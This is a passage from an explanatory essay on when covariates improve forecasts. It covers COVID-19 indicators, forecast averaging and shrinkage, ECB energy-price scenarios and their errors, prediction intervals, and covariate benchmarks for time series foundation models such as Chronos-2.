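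The benchmark was an autoregressive model, which predicts cases from the current case rate and the rates 7 and 14 days earlier. It was a serious benchmark, competitive with many of the leading models submitted to the official US forecasting hub. Each of five rival models added the same three lags of one indicator:

- the share of outpatient visits mainly about COVID-like symptoms, from the insurance claims of the company Change Healthcare
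- the same share, from the claims of other health systems
- the share of outpatient visits with confirmed COVID-19, also from Change Healthcare
- the share of people who knew someone ill with COVID-like symptoms in their community, from a survey run with Facebook
- the volume of Google searches about loss of smell or taste

The equations predicted seven quantiles of the case rate, and the score rewarded narrow intervals that contained the outcome. For each forecast date, the researchers re-estimated the equations on the latest 21 days of data from all regions, 6,426 observations in total. Except for the Google searches, they used only the data available on that date, before later revisions.

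Four of the five indicators improved the forecasts on average. The fifth, Change Healthcare's measure of COVID-like symptoms, did about as well as the benchmark. The best models scored about 20% better than a flat line at the latest case rate, but the autoregressive model accounted for part of that margin. At the longest horizons the margin shrank to about 10%. The gains from the indicators also generally faded with the horizon, although the survey still helped at three weeks. McDonald and colleagues call the gains modest but consistent.

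To check whether any extra variable would have had the same effect, they also replaced each indicator with random draws from its own history. These fake indicators brought essentially no improvement, so the real ones contained information about future cases that past cases lacked.

Unfortunately, the indicators helped most when cases were flat or falling. When cases were rising, all the models did worse, and only the one with Google searches beat the benchmark on average. That result deserves less weight because a health department could not have made those forecasts in 2020. Google did not begin publishing the series until September 2020, and for the rest of the year it appeared at least a week late. The researchers used the final values with no delay, on the grounds that the delay was avoidable.

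In a parallel test that used final, revised data for every indicator, the models looked up to 10% more accurate than they really were. Change Healthcare's measure of COVID-like symptoms was among the best indicators in that test. But its early values were heavily revised as late claims arrived, which apparently removed most of its usefulness in real time.

The indicators' benefit was less clear for whole states. McDonald and colleagues suggest that the benchmark does better there because state case counts are less noisy, and that part of the regional gain came from averaging out noise. If so, an indicator helps partly by improving the estimate of how many people are ill now, which is less than one would hope for from an early warning.

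### Averaging the forecasts with and without the covariate

The method that takes the least work is to average a forecast made with the covariate and one made without it. If the two equations differ only in the covariate term, and the covariate is measured from its average, this is the same as giving the covariate's forecast a weight of one half. In the noisy example, averaging would cut the covariate's share of the MSE by 37.5%, close to the 40% cut from the best weight. The equal average beats both original forecasts whenever the best weight is between 0.25 and 0.75.

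Clark and McCracken (2008), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, studied such averages for a related problem. Two models are nested if setting some of the larger model's coefficients to zero gives the smaller one. The paper starts from the common finding that autoregressive models of economic series often forecast better than models with additional variables. This can happen even when the additional variables belong in the model. In their earlier simulations, inflation depended on the output gap (the difference between actual and potential output), yet a model using only past inflation often forecast at least as well as the true model, because the output gap's effect was too weak to make up for the error in estimating it.

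In the simplest case, with one covariate whose value the forecaster knows, the best weight on the forecast without the covariate is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + n b^2\,\text{Var}(x)/\sigma^2}$$

where n is the number of observations, b the covariate's coefficient and σ² the variance of the equation's errors. The fraction in the denominator compares the covariate's signal with the noise from estimating its coefficient. If it equals 1, the two models are equally accurate and the best forecast is their simple average. If it equals 4, the forecast without the covariate gets a weight of 0.2.

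In Clark and McCracken's simulations and applications, the gains from averaging were usually small or modest but very consistent. Equal weights typically did at least as well as more complicated ones. In *Pooling of forecasts*, Hendry and Clements (2004) conclude that a simple average may beat estimated weights when the models are wrong in different ways. An average can still be worse than the more accurate of the two forecasts, as in the advertising example from the first section.

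Clark and McCracken (2007), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the benefit of averaging vanishes as the record grows, because the coefficients become more precise. But this applies only to errors in the coefficients. Errors in the covariate's forecast are just as large after a thousand observations as after ten, so forecasts from a weather service that always exaggerates still need shrinking however long the record is.

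### The cost of estimating the weight

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the right weight, so the forecaster has to estimate it.

Suppose that the covariate's forecast is efficient, meaning that its errors are uncorrelated with the forecast itself, and that the forecaster regresses the target on n past forecasts:

$$y = \beta\hat{x} + \big[\beta(x - \hat{x}) + \varepsilon\big]$$

The bracket is the error of this equation, and its variance is Var(ε) + β²MSE_x. As before, estimating the coefficient adds roughly 1/n of the error variance to the MSE. Including the covariate therefore helps if

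$$\beta^2\,\text{Var}(\hat{x}) > \frac{\text{Var}(\varepsilon) + \beta^2\,\text{MSE}_x}{n}$$

For the wheat equation, with β = −0.4, Var(x) = 2 and Var(ε) = 0.1, the requirement looks like this:

| Ratio r of the temperature forecasts | Gain if the coefficient were known | Past harvests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.160 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0.064 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.032 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 0.016 | 26 |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 131 |

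The formula is only approximate for very short records, so the first rows do not justify running a regression on two harvests. But estimation is an obstacle mainly when the covariate's forecasts are barely informative, and in those cases there is little to gain from using them.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, derive the same rule for covariates with known future values. They compare an equation that has an intercept and two covariates with one that omits the second covariate. If σ² is the error variance of the larger equation, the two MSEs are

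$$\sigma^2\Big(1 + \frac{3}{n}\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2\Big(1 + \frac{\psi^2}{n}\Big)\Big(1 + \frac{2}{n}\Big)$$

ψ² measures how strong the second covariate's effect is relative to how precisely the data can estimate it, using only the variation in that covariate that the first does not share. The larger equation forecasts better if ψ² exceeds n/(n + 2), which is practically 1. The published version, *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, finds that the threshold of 1 still applies when the covariates' future values are unknown.

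A forecaster observes only the t-statistic, not ψ², and the squared t-statistic averages about ψ² + 1. Castle and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a covariate if its squared t-statistic is above 2, which corresponds to a significance level of 16%, much looser than the usual 5%. Selection has a fairly small effect on the MSE. With 50 observations, selecting at the 5% level instead of always keeping the covariate lowers the MSE by 1.8% if the covariate is irrelevant and raises it by about 3% in the worst case.

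Small increases in forecast error add up if there are many covariates. Estimating coefficients for ten irrelevant ones from 50 observations would raise the MSE by roughly 20%. The COVID-19 equations had 6,426 observations and at most six lagged terms, so this problem hardly affected them, even though observations from neighbouring days and regions are far from independent.

The forecaster can also reduce estimation error by estimating the weight w* separately from β. Records of temperature and yield may go back much further than the archive of temperature forecasts, in which case the forecaster can use the long record to estimate β and the archive to estimate w*. In the noisy example, estimating w* from ten past forecasts would add about 0.06 to the covariate's share of the MSE, so the cut would be about 34% instead of 40%.

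If there is good evidence that the covariate's forecasts are efficient, the plug-in forecast adds even less error. With r = 0.9 and ten harvests, estimating the wheat coefficient on actual temperatures adds only about 0.001 to the MSE, compared with 0.039 for a regression on forecast temperatures. The regression on forecasts adds more because errors in the temperature forecasts make the relationship noisier, and because the forecasts vary less than the temperatures do. However, it protects against temperature forecasts that turn out to be too extreme.

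Ashley (2006), in *Beyond Optimal Forecasting*, addresses the same objection for forecasts in general. When the forecaster has to estimate the conditional expectation from a small sample, the estimate with the lowest MSE is one shrunk towards zero. Under a further condition, shrinking is better for every loss function that increases with the size of the error. The right amount of shrinkage depends on how noisy the estimate is, which the forecaster must also estimate. In simulations with many different regression models, shrinking by an estimated amount still typically brought modest improvements when the noise was substantial.

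## The case for conditional forecasts as answers to what-if questions

Leaving out a covariate or shrinking its coefficient can make forecasts more accurate, but a planner may want the covariate in the equation even if it doesn't improve accuracy. A forecast of inflation from past inflation may be hard to beat, yet a central bank can't use it to estimate what a doubling of the oil price would do. Likewise, a farmer considering irrigation needs to know how much a hot summer would cut the harvest, whether or not anyone can forecast next summer's weather. Forecasts of AI capabilities under an assumed slowdown in computing power serve the same purpose.

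For such questions the farmer needs the full effect of 0.4 tonnes per degree, not the shrunken coefficient that gives the most accurate forecasts.

### How forecasters make a conditional forecast

The forecaster chooses a path for the covariate, puts it into the equation and compares the result with a baseline. Hendry and Pretis (2023), in *Analysing differences between scenarios*, use an equation in which the target also depends on its own previous value:

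$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_t + \lambda y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

In their artificial example, β₁ is 0.5 and λ is 0.3. Suppose the covariate is one unit above its baseline from the next period onwards. The target is then 0.5 above its own baseline in the first period and 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 above it in the second. The gap levels off at 0.5/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.71.

Central banks do this with many equations at once. Every quarter, European Central Bank (ECB) staff, sometimes with the euro area's national central banks, publish projections of growth and inflation conditional on paths for energy prices, exchange rates and interest rates. The ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026) uses oil and gas prices from futures markets, where traders agree today on a price for later delivery, and holds exchange rates at their average over the ten working days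 to 21 May. The resulting oil price averages $97 a barrel in 2026 and falls to $77 in 2028.

Other institutions choose differently. As of 2022, the OECD and the Reserve Bank of Australia assumed a constant oil price, and the Bank of England used futures for six months and a constant price after that. Because of this choice, two forecasters with the same models could publish inflation figures a percentage point apart. The ECB's June 2026 baseline puts 2027 inflation at 2.3%, but it would be 3.3% if oil and gas prices stayed at their May level.

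### Separating errors in the assumptions from errors in the model

Once the outcome is known, the forecaster can use the identity from the first section to separate the error due to the assumed path from the rest of the error.

For example, the ECB's models imply that oil prices 14% above the baseline and gas prices 18% above it would raise inflation in 2026 by 0.4 points. Suppose energy prices turn out that much higher, and inflation is 3.6% instead of the projected 3.0%. The energy assumptions then account for 0.4 points of the error. The remaining 0.2 points come from the model, the other assumptions, the staff's judgement and shocks that nobody included.

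ECB economists applied this method after inflation surged in 2021. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2022) report in *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections* that inflation in the first quarter of 2022 was 2.0 points higher than staff had projected in December 2021, the largest error at that horizon since the projections began in 1998. Errors in the assumptions and the related errors in energy inflation contributed 1.6 points, compared with a typical 0.2 before the pandemic. On average, the assumptions explained about three-quarters of the recent errors. Futures markets had not anticipated the rise in energy prices. Assuming a constant oil price would have been slightly more accurate, but the difference would have been minimal relative to the errors.

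The 1.6 points probably overstate the role of the assumptions. Chahad and colleagues measured the direct effect of gas and electricity prices as the part of the error in energy inflation that oil prices and the exchange rate could not explain. If suppliers passed on higher wholesale prices faster than the models allowed, the extra inflation was counted there too, even though it was a fault of the models rather than the assumptions. This seems to have happened, since wholesale electricity prices in some countries reached consumers almost immediately, when in the past that had taken three to twelve months.

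The assumptions explained less of the error in inflation projections as 2022 went on. *An updated assessment of short-term inflation projections by Eurosystem and ECB staff* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that errors in food and other non-energy prices that the assumptions could not explain made up half of the total error in the third quarter and almost all of it in the fourth.

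The ECB then modelled the effect of gas prices separately, which made it easier to distinguish errors caused by energy price assumptions from other errors. *An update on the accuracy of recent Eurosystem/ECB staff projections* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2024) found that ex post forecasts, made with the actual paths of oil and gas prices, would still have predicted far too little energy inflation in 2022 and far too much in early 2023. Before the pandemic, errors in the oil price had typically explained about 90% of the error in energy inflation one quarter ahead, but from 2020 to 2023 they explained only about 40%.

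Energy, which makes up less than a tenth of the consumer price basket, is still the main source of short-term errors, though the errors have become much smaller. In 2025 the projections for the next quarter missed by about 0.3 points on average, as they had before the pandemic. The ECB attributes around 60% of these errors to unexpected changes in energy prices, and 70% of the small error in the first quarter of 2026, when war broke out in the Middle East.

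A split like this shows the people who maintain the models what to repair, but someone who relied on the December 2021 projection in a wage negotiation was affected by the whole 2.0 points.

### Scenarios for the 2026 energy shock

The war disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's supply. The ECB's staff published three scenarios with different energy prices alongside their June 2026 baseline. They based these prices on options, whose market values imply a probability distribution for future oil and gas prices. The milder scenario follows the 25th percentile of that distribution, the adverse one the 75th, and the severe one the 95th.

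| Scenario | Oil price, third quarter of 2026 | Inflation 2026 | Inflation 2027 | Inflation 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | $88 | 2.9% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Baseline | about $103 | 3.0% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Adverse | $122 | 3.3% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Severe | $166 | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% |

The ECB states that the scenarios are not forecasts and that its staff assign no probabilities to them. Lane's slides, *Outlook for the euro area economy* (2026), show that the September 2026 projections kept the same three scenarios, with energy prices updated to 19 August.

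Besides changing energy prices, the adverse and severe scenarios assume greater uncertainty in financial markets and a stronger effect of energy costs on wages and other prices. In a separate calculation that changed only energy prices, the 95th percentile added 2.1 points to inflation in 2027, while the severe scenario adds 3.0. Most of the 0.9-point difference presumably comes from the additional assumptions, although the two calculations also used different sets of models.

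All the scenarios keep monetary and fiscal policy as in the baseline. That is hardly realistic with inflation above 5%, and the ECB concedes that tighter policy would probably offset part of the rise. But the scenarios address the right question for the people who set interest rates, who want to know what would happen if they did not react so that they can decide whether to.

When the ECB raised interest rates by a quarter of a point in June 2026, it argued that the increase was appropriate across the various scenarios, according to Funds Society's *ECB raises interest rates by 25 basis points*. If a decision is right in every scenario that matters, the planner doesn't need to know which one will happen. Scenarios are less helpful when the best decision differs between them, because the planner then needs at least a rough idea of their probabilities.

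### Intervals that treat the assumed path as certain

The main danger is that someone mistakes a conditional forecast and its interval for a forecast of what will happen. The standard regression interval allows for the equation's error and for error in the estimated coefficients, but not for error in the covariate.

Feldstein (1971), in *The Error of Forecast in Econometric Models*, gave formulae that add this allowance for both a single equation and a complete system of equations. A system requires the covariances of the forecasts as well as their variances, because an unexpected oil price will cause errors in several forecasts at once.

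With one covariate, measured from its average, the calculation is short. The forecaster has an estimate b of the coefficient β and a forecast x̂ of the covariate. Write the true values as β = b + v and x = x̂ + u, where v and u are errors with an average of zero. Since y = βx + ε, the forecast bx̂ misses by

$$y - b\hat{x} = bu + \hat{x}v + uv + \varepsilon$$

If u, v and ε are independent and V is the variance of u, the variance of this error is

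$$b^2V + \hat{x}^2\,\text{Var}(b) + V\,\text{Var}(b) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

The first term strictly calls for β², but since β is unknown, the forecaster uses b².

Suppose a weather service whose forecast errors have a variance of 1 predicts that next summer will be two degrees above average. The estimate b from ten harvests is −0.4, and Var(ε) is 0.1 as before. With a temperature variance of 2, Var(b) is 0.1/(10 × 2) = 0.005.

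| Source of error | Term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature forecast | b²V | 0.160 |
| Estimated coefficient | x̂² Var(b) | 0.020 |
| Product of the two errors | V Var(b) | 0.005 |
| Equation's own error | Var(ε) | 0.100 |
| Total | | 0.285 |

The standard formula leaves out both terms with V and gives a variance of 0.12. Its 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus 0.68 tonnes (1.96 × √0.12), but the full variance gives plus or minus 1.05 tonnes. The narrower interval would contain the actual harvest only about 80% of the time.

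A longer record does not help. With a thousand harvests, the coefficient estimate is almost exact, so the standard interval shrinks further, but the error in the temperature forecast stays the same. The interval then contains the harvest about 78% of the time. A stronger effect of temperature also makes the interval less reliable. If each degree reduced the harvest by 0.8 tonnes instead of 0.4, the standard interval from ten harvests would contain the outcome only 56% of the time.

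The narrower interval is correct for the farmer who asks about a summer exactly two degrees above average. Tashman (2018) makes the same distinction in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models*, warning practitioners that the usual intervals assume the forecaster knows or can control the future values of the covariates. A shop that sets its own prices can use these intervals to forecast the effect of a price cut, but they will be too narrow if the covariate is a competitor's price.

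Even the full variance does not give an exact interval, because the multiplier 1.96 assumes that the forecast error is normally distributed. McCullough (1996), in *Consistent forecast intervals when the forecast-period exogenous variables are stochastic*, points out that it is not, even when the errors in the covariates' forecasts are jointly normal. The forecast error includes the product uv, and the product of two normal variables is not normal. McCullough proposed a bootstrap instead. In this kind of method, the forecaster re-estimates the coefficient on many resampled versions of the data, combines each estimate with a random draw of the covariate and of the equation's error, and takes the interval from the spread of the results. In McCullough's simulations, bootstrap intervals could contain the outcome about as often as they should.

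In the wheat example the product accounts for less than 2% of the variance, so the normal interval is good enough. The correction matters when the coefficient estimate and the covariate forecast are both poor.

A larger practical problem is that the forecaster has to estimate V from past errors. Errors in the ECB's assumptions typically moved its inflation projections by 0.2 points before the pandemic and by as much as 1.6 points in early 2022. An interval based on the pre-pandemic errors would have allowed for error in the covariate but still been much too narrow in early 2022.

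### When to trust the difference between two scenarios

Planners often care more about the difference between two conditional forecasts than about the level of either. The difference is easier to get right in one way, because both forecasts contain the same intercept, starting point and unknown shock, which cancel. In the single-covariate equation above, raising x by δ changes the next period's forecast by bδ, regardless of any error in measuring today's value of y.

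For the same reason, the comparison provides no new evidence that the covariate matters. The difference bδ has a standard error δ times that of b, so it has the same t-statistic as b, whatever the size of δ. Hendry and Pretis show that this also holds several periods ahead.

Things get harder when the equation has a second covariate that may respond to the first. For example, when the Bank of England raises interest rates, demand falls, and lower demand reduces inflation. An equation with both interest rates and demand will miss this part of the effect if the forecaster changes interest rates and leaves demand as it was. In symbols, if y depends on x₁ and x₂ with coefficients β₁ and β₂, and x₂ changes by π for each unit of x₁, the full effect of one unit of x₁ is

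$$\beta_1 + \beta_2\pi$$

A forecaster who holds x₂ fixed gets only β₁. One who drops x₂ from the equation gets the full effect, because the coefficient on x₁ then picks up the indirect part as well. An equation that leaves out a relevant variable can therefore give the better answer. Hendry and Pretis distinguish four cases, assuming that the equation with both covariates was correct for the past:

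| When x₁ changes | Equation with x₁ and x₂, holding x₂ fixed | Equation with x₁ only |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ does not respond | correct on average | biased |
| x₂ responds as it did in the past | biased | correct on average |
| x₂ responds in a new way | unreliable | unreliable |
| the equation for y itself changes | unreliable | unreliable |

Their example of a stable response is agriculture in Indonesia from 1962 to 2012. They asked how annual growth in agricultural output would change if temperature variability rose by two standard deviations. The equation with temperature variability and rainfall gave a fall of 1.7 percentage points. But years with more variable temperatures also had less rain, which accounted for another 0.9 points. The total of 2.6 points matched the result from an equation without rainfall.

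The larger figure is right only if rainfall keeps responding to temperature in the same way. To check, Hendry and Pretis tested whether this relationship changed in four years with unusually variable temperatures (1963, 1982, 1994 and 1997). They found no sign that it had (p = 0.41), but with only four such years, the test could easily have missed a real change.

Their other example was the share of wages in the UK's national income. The scenario lowered unemployment by two percentage points in every year from 2007 to 2014. Inflation also affects the wage share, so the forecaster needs to know how inflation responds to unemployment. But between 1861 and 2006 that relationship shifted when the level of unemployment shifted, and the same kind of test rejected its stability at the 0.1% level. An equation without inflation would therefore not give the right difference, however well it fitted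 the past.

The ECB's experience belongs in the last row of the table. After the large shocks of 2021 and 2022, energy costs fed into consumer prices much more strongly than the standard models implied, so its staff strengthened this link in the adverse and severe scenarios of 2026. They kept it weaker than in 2021–24 because demand and the labour market were weaker. This seems sensible, but it rests partly on judgement, and the standard errors of the models' coefficients don't include the risk that the adjustment is wrong.

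Even an excellent scenario may be impossible to check against events, because people react to it. When modellers estimated that half a million people in the UK might die under the government's initial approach to COVID-19, the government changed its policy. The later, lower death toll therefore couldn't be used to check the original estimate.

### From scenarios to an unconditional forecast

A forecaster can turn a set of conditional forecasts into an unconditional one by weighting each path by its probability. If the paths cover all the possibilities and do not overlap, and path k has probability pₖ, then

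$$E[y] = \sum_k p_k\,E[y\,|\,\text{path } k]$$

The ECB's figures for 2027 can serve as an illustration, with invented probabilities of 30% for the milder scenario, 40% for the baseline, 20% for the adverse and 10% for the severe one:

$$0.3 \times 1.8 + 0.4 \times 2.3 + 0.2 \times 3.0 + 0.1 \times 5.3 = 2.6$$

The baseline is the most likely of the four scenarios, but the weighted forecast of 2.6% is higher than the baseline's 2.3% because the severe scenario, though unlikely, lies far from the others. With a linear equation, the forecaster could get the same answer by putting in the average path instead of running each scenario. This doesn't work when large shocks have disproportionate effects, as the ECB's staff assume they do.

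The weights can also be used to calculate the variance of the unconditional forecast, which is the weighted average of the variances within the scenarios plus the variance between them. In the example, the differences between the scenarios contribute a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point, which an interval around the baseline would omit.

It is difficult to assign probabilities to the scenarios. The percentiles used to define them cannot serve as weights, because the 95th percentile is a point in the distribution of energy prices, not the probability of a scenario. Option prices also include what buyers will pay for protection against expensive oil, so the implied distribution may overstate the chance of high prices. Any set of weights is also a forecast of the covariate. If the forecaster cannot judge the likely course of oil prices, the weighted forecast may still be less accurate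 than a univariate one, even if every scenario correctly describes how its oil price would affect inflation.

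## How well the covariate can be forecast: weather, sales, disease and ecology

Tomorrow's temperature is much easier to forecast than the price of oil in two years, and a shop can know its own prices for next month exactly. If covariates fail mainly because they are forecast badly, they should help most in fields where forecasters know them in advance or can predict them well. The evidence broadly supports this, but in several studies a covariate added little even when the forecaster had its actual values.

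### Electricity and gas demand

Cold weather raises electricity demand through heating, and hot weather raises it through air conditioning. Makridakis and colleagues note that demand tends to be lowest on mild days of around 20 degrees Celsius. Meteorologists can forecast temperature well only a few days ahead, so temperature forecasts should help most with predicting demand over those days.

For household gas demand, *Forecasting residential gas demand* (2019) arrives at the formula given earlier for the error of a plug-in forecast. If s is the model's root mean squared error (RMSE) with the actual temperature, α the change in demand per degree, and σ the RMSE of the temperature forecast, then

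$$\text{RMSE}_{\text{demand}} = \sqrt{s^2 + \alpha^2\sigma^2}$$

Suppose that s is 4% of demand and that each degree changes demand by 2% (both numbers are invented):

| RMSE of the temperature forecast | RMSE of the demand forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 4.0% |
| 1 degree | 4.5% |
| 2 degrees | 5.7% |
| 3 degrees | 7.2% |
| 4 degrees | 8.9% |

The first degree of temperature error adds half a percentage point to the error of the demand forecast and the fourth adds 1.7, so a good temperature forecast is almost as useful as the actual temperature. If temperatures typically differ from the seasonal norm by 4 degrees, the last row of the table applies to a forecaster who knows only the norm. As the horizon lengthens, the temperature forecast gets worse until it is no better than the norm and no longer improves the demand forecast. At short horizons, temperature adds less to a good univariate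 forecast because yesterday's demand already reflects yesterday's weather.

Electricity adds a further complication because demand rises as the temperature moves away from 20 degrees in either direction. If the temperature forecast is 20 degrees, an error in either direction makes demand higher than the plug-in forecast. If demand rises 2% per degree on each side and temperature errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the plug-in forecast is too low by an average of 3.2%. The forecaster can avoid this bias by averaging demand over the likely temperatures instead of using only the central one.

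Temperature doesn't improve every demand forecast. *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (2018) compares forecasts made without temperature, with forecast temperature and with actual temperature for low-voltage networks, the last stretch of the grid before homes and small businesses. Temperature made very little difference. It made three methods slightly worse, and using forecast temperature reduced the accuracy of two others by at most 1.7%. Adding earlier temperatures had no effect. Since even the actual temperature didn't help, better weather forecasts would not have improved the demand forecasts.

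Where the weather matters more, a forecaster can try to improve the weather forecast before using it. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) describes a contest to forecast hourly electricity demand 16 to 40 hours ahead, in which the organisers supplied both past weather forecasts and the weather that followed. The winning team studied the errors in those forecasts, corrected the forecasts, and compared the results with the originals and with a repeat of the latest daily value. This applies the idea of estimating a weight from past forecasts to each weather variable.

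Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, varied the quality of the covariates directly. They forecast hourly demand one day ahead for New England, California and an unnamed North American utility, with a year of test data for each. One of their models was Chronos-2, an Amazon neural network already trained on many different series. They trained it further on each dataset and tested it without future covariates, with the actual future values, and with those values plus random noise. At a noise level of 1, the noise was as large as the typical error of an ARIMA forecast of the same covariate.

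The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of demand. The first row is for Moirai 2.0, the best of the univariate models, and the others are for Chronos-2.

| Information used | New England | Utility | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past demand only | 3.52 | 3.06 | 2.85 |
| Past demand and past covariates | 3.23 | 2.69 | 2.55 |
| … plus actual future covariates | 1.67 | 1.99 | 2.13 |
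| … plus future covariates, noise level 0.5 | 1.94 | 2.21 | 2.32 |
| … plus future covariates, noise level 1 | 2.46 | 2.58 | 2.60 |
| … plus future covariates, noise level 5 | 7.29 | 5.62 | 3.75 |

The utility's only covariate besides the calendar was temperature, and using the actual future temperatures cut the error by about a quarter. Noise level 1 removed most of that gain, and at level 5 the error was twice as high as without future temperatures. In California, where the covariates also included solar and wind generation, using their future values made the error slightly higher even at noise level 1. The New England column is of little use for judging the effect of weather, because its covariates included the grid operator's own forecast of demand.

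The effect of noisy covariates also depended on the model. TimesNet, a network designed to detect repeating cycles, had an error of 3.08% in California without future covariates and 2.50% with them at noise level 1. The same noisy values made Chronos-2 slightly less accurate. Kaljevic and colleagues suggest that TimesNet's focus on cycles may protect it from random noise, but they did not test this.

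The noise levels are only a rough substitute for forecast horizons. Kaljevic and colleagues drew the noise independently for each hour, whereas a real forecast that is too warm at noon is often too warm all afternoon. A model can average out independent errors more easily than persistent ones. On the other hand, they added the noise only when making the forecasts. A model trained on noisy covariates could have learned to give them less weight.

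### Prices and promotions in retail

Retailers know their own prices and promotions in advance. According to Makridakis and colleagues, a study by Ma, Fildes and Huang (2016) found that a product's own variables substantially improved sales forecasts, compared with a time-series method that adjusted for promotions. Promotions of competing products added little.

A supermarket sets the promotions of the competing brands on its own shelves, so it doesn't have to forecast them. If knowing those promotions does little to improve a product's sales forecast, they must have a weak effect on its sales or overlap with what the model already contains.

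Covariates known in advance can help a great deal. *t0* (2026), a report on the forecasting model t0, compares the model's forecasts with and without covariates. For daily sales at the Rossmann drugstore chain, forecast 48 days ahead, adding planned promotions, holidays and opening days cut the quantile loss by 43%. Quantile loss measures error across the whole range of forecast outcomes. Some of the gain must come from the opening days, since a closed shop sells nothing and past sales may not show when a shop will close.

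The M5 competition, a 2020 contest to forecast sales at Walmart, provides less clear evidence. Its data cover 30,490 product-store combinations. In *t0*, eight covariates describing prices, events and the days on which customers receive food stamps changed the loss on weekly and monthly sales by less than 2% in either direction. However, the model's training data had included M5, so covariates may have helped it less than they would help a model that had not seen the data. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, cite an earlier model, TSMixer, which gained more from related series on M5 than on common long-horizon benchmarks.

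Knowing a future price exactly does little to improve a sales forecast if the price rarely changes. Similarly, knowing when a holiday falls may add little to a forecast of monthly sales, because a holiday can move sales from one day to another and leave the monthly total almost unchanged.

### Infectious diseases

Johansson and colleagues (2016) found in *Evaluating the performance of infectious disease forecasts* that adding climate variables did not significantly improve a seasonal autoregressive model of dengue in Mexico, even though temperature and rain affect the number of mosquitoes, which spread the disease. The model predicts dengue from recent cases and from cases at the same time in earlier years. Recent cases mattered most for short-term forecasts, and the seasonal pattern mattered most for long-term ones.

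Climate may still affect dengue. As with ice cream sales, the seasonal pattern already captures the usual weather, and an unusually wet month may have raised the latest case count by the time of the forecast.

Data on the disease in other places may be more useful. In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) forecast acute respiratory infections and influenza-like illness in 31 European countries on 67 dates between October 2024 and January 2026. With only each country's own past rates, Chronos-2 was competitive one week ahead with the combined forecast that the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control collects from specialist teams, and more accurate beyond one week. Forecasting all the countries together improved the forecasts further. Like the lagged indicators of COVID-19, the other countries' past rates are already on record when the forecaster needs them.

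### Birds, rivers and carbon

In *Forecasting biodiversity in breeding birds using best practices*, Harris, Taylor and White (2018) forecast the number of bird species at sites across the United States. They compared six approaches, some of which used environmental conditions. None consistently beat a baseline that predicted a constant number of species at each site.

A model can explain the differences between sites very well and still fail to beat a baseline based on each site's own past. For example, climate may explain why a wet forest has many more species than a desert. But if the number of species in each place changes little from year to year, past counts already contain most of that information, so the model has to predict the changes to beat the baseline.

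River flow is different, because heavy rain can raise it within hours or days. Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on 1,582 river catchments in Germany and scored it by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is one minus the ratio of the MSE to the variance of the flow. The median score was 0.15 without weather data and 0.68 with it. A network designed for rivers scored 0.90 with weather data, so the relationship between weather and flow is even stronger than Chronos-2 could infer from each river's history.

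These are ex post scores because the model receives the rain that actually fell. A flood service that has to use forecast rain would score lower.

The same problem affects a test on ecosystems. Ansari and colleagues predicted the daily exchange of carbon and heat between land and air at 65 sites from June to August 2020. The covariates were air temperature, sunlight and the dryness of the air. Chronos-2 was clearly more accurate with them than without. Ansari and colleagues mention planning irrigation as a possible use, but the forecaster would then need to predict each day's sunlight. Several weeks ahead, most of the advantage over a seasonal univariate forecast would probably disappear.

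### Machine-learning forecasters that accept covariates

Chronos-2 is a *time series foundation model*, a neural network trained on many varied series so that it can forecast new ones without further training. Many of the training series were artificial, and its developers linked them in known ways, with some links acting immediately and others after a delay.

The user gives the model past values of the target and the covariates, along with any future covariate values. The model cuts each series into short segments, then alternates between comparing segments within a series and comparing different series over the same period. These comparisons let it infer from the supplied history how the target moves with the covariates, and it applies that relationship to the forecast period. It outputs a set of quantiles, which give the user a central forecast and an interval.

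A mask marks which future values are missing, but the input can't record how reliable the supplied values are. If the user supplies measured temperatures for the past and forecast temperatures for the future, the result is a plug-in forecast. If the user also supplied archived forecasts for the past, the model could infer how closely demand follows the forecasts. This resembles regressing the target on past forecasts of the covariate.

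*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used test for such models, with 100 forecasting tasks, 42 of which have covariates that change over time. The skill score is the percentage by which a model reduces the quantile loss compared with repeating the previous season's values. On those 42 tasks, Chronos-2 scored 47.0% with covariates and 40.9% without them, so the covariates lowered its loss by about 10%. The first report on the model, *Chronos-2* (2025), also found that its ability to combine series helped most on the tasks with covariates.

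In *t0*, covariates improved forecasts by about 10% on the 30 tasks that supply their future values and by about 4% on the 12 that supply only past values. The two groups contain different tasks, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure the benefit of having future values. Covariates made the forecasts worse in 11 of the 30 tasks with future values and in 3 of the other 12.

### Whether the benchmark's "known" covariates are really known

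For some of the 30 tasks, fev-bench supplies future values that a real forecaster would not have. They fall into four groups:

- Five tasks forecast electricity prices for the next day from grid operators' forecasts of demand or generation, which traders can use too.
- Fifteen concern retail and fashion. Most of their covariates are things a shop could plan or look up, such as prices, promotions and holidays.
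- Eight forecast electricity demand or solar generation using the weather.
- Two concern air quality.

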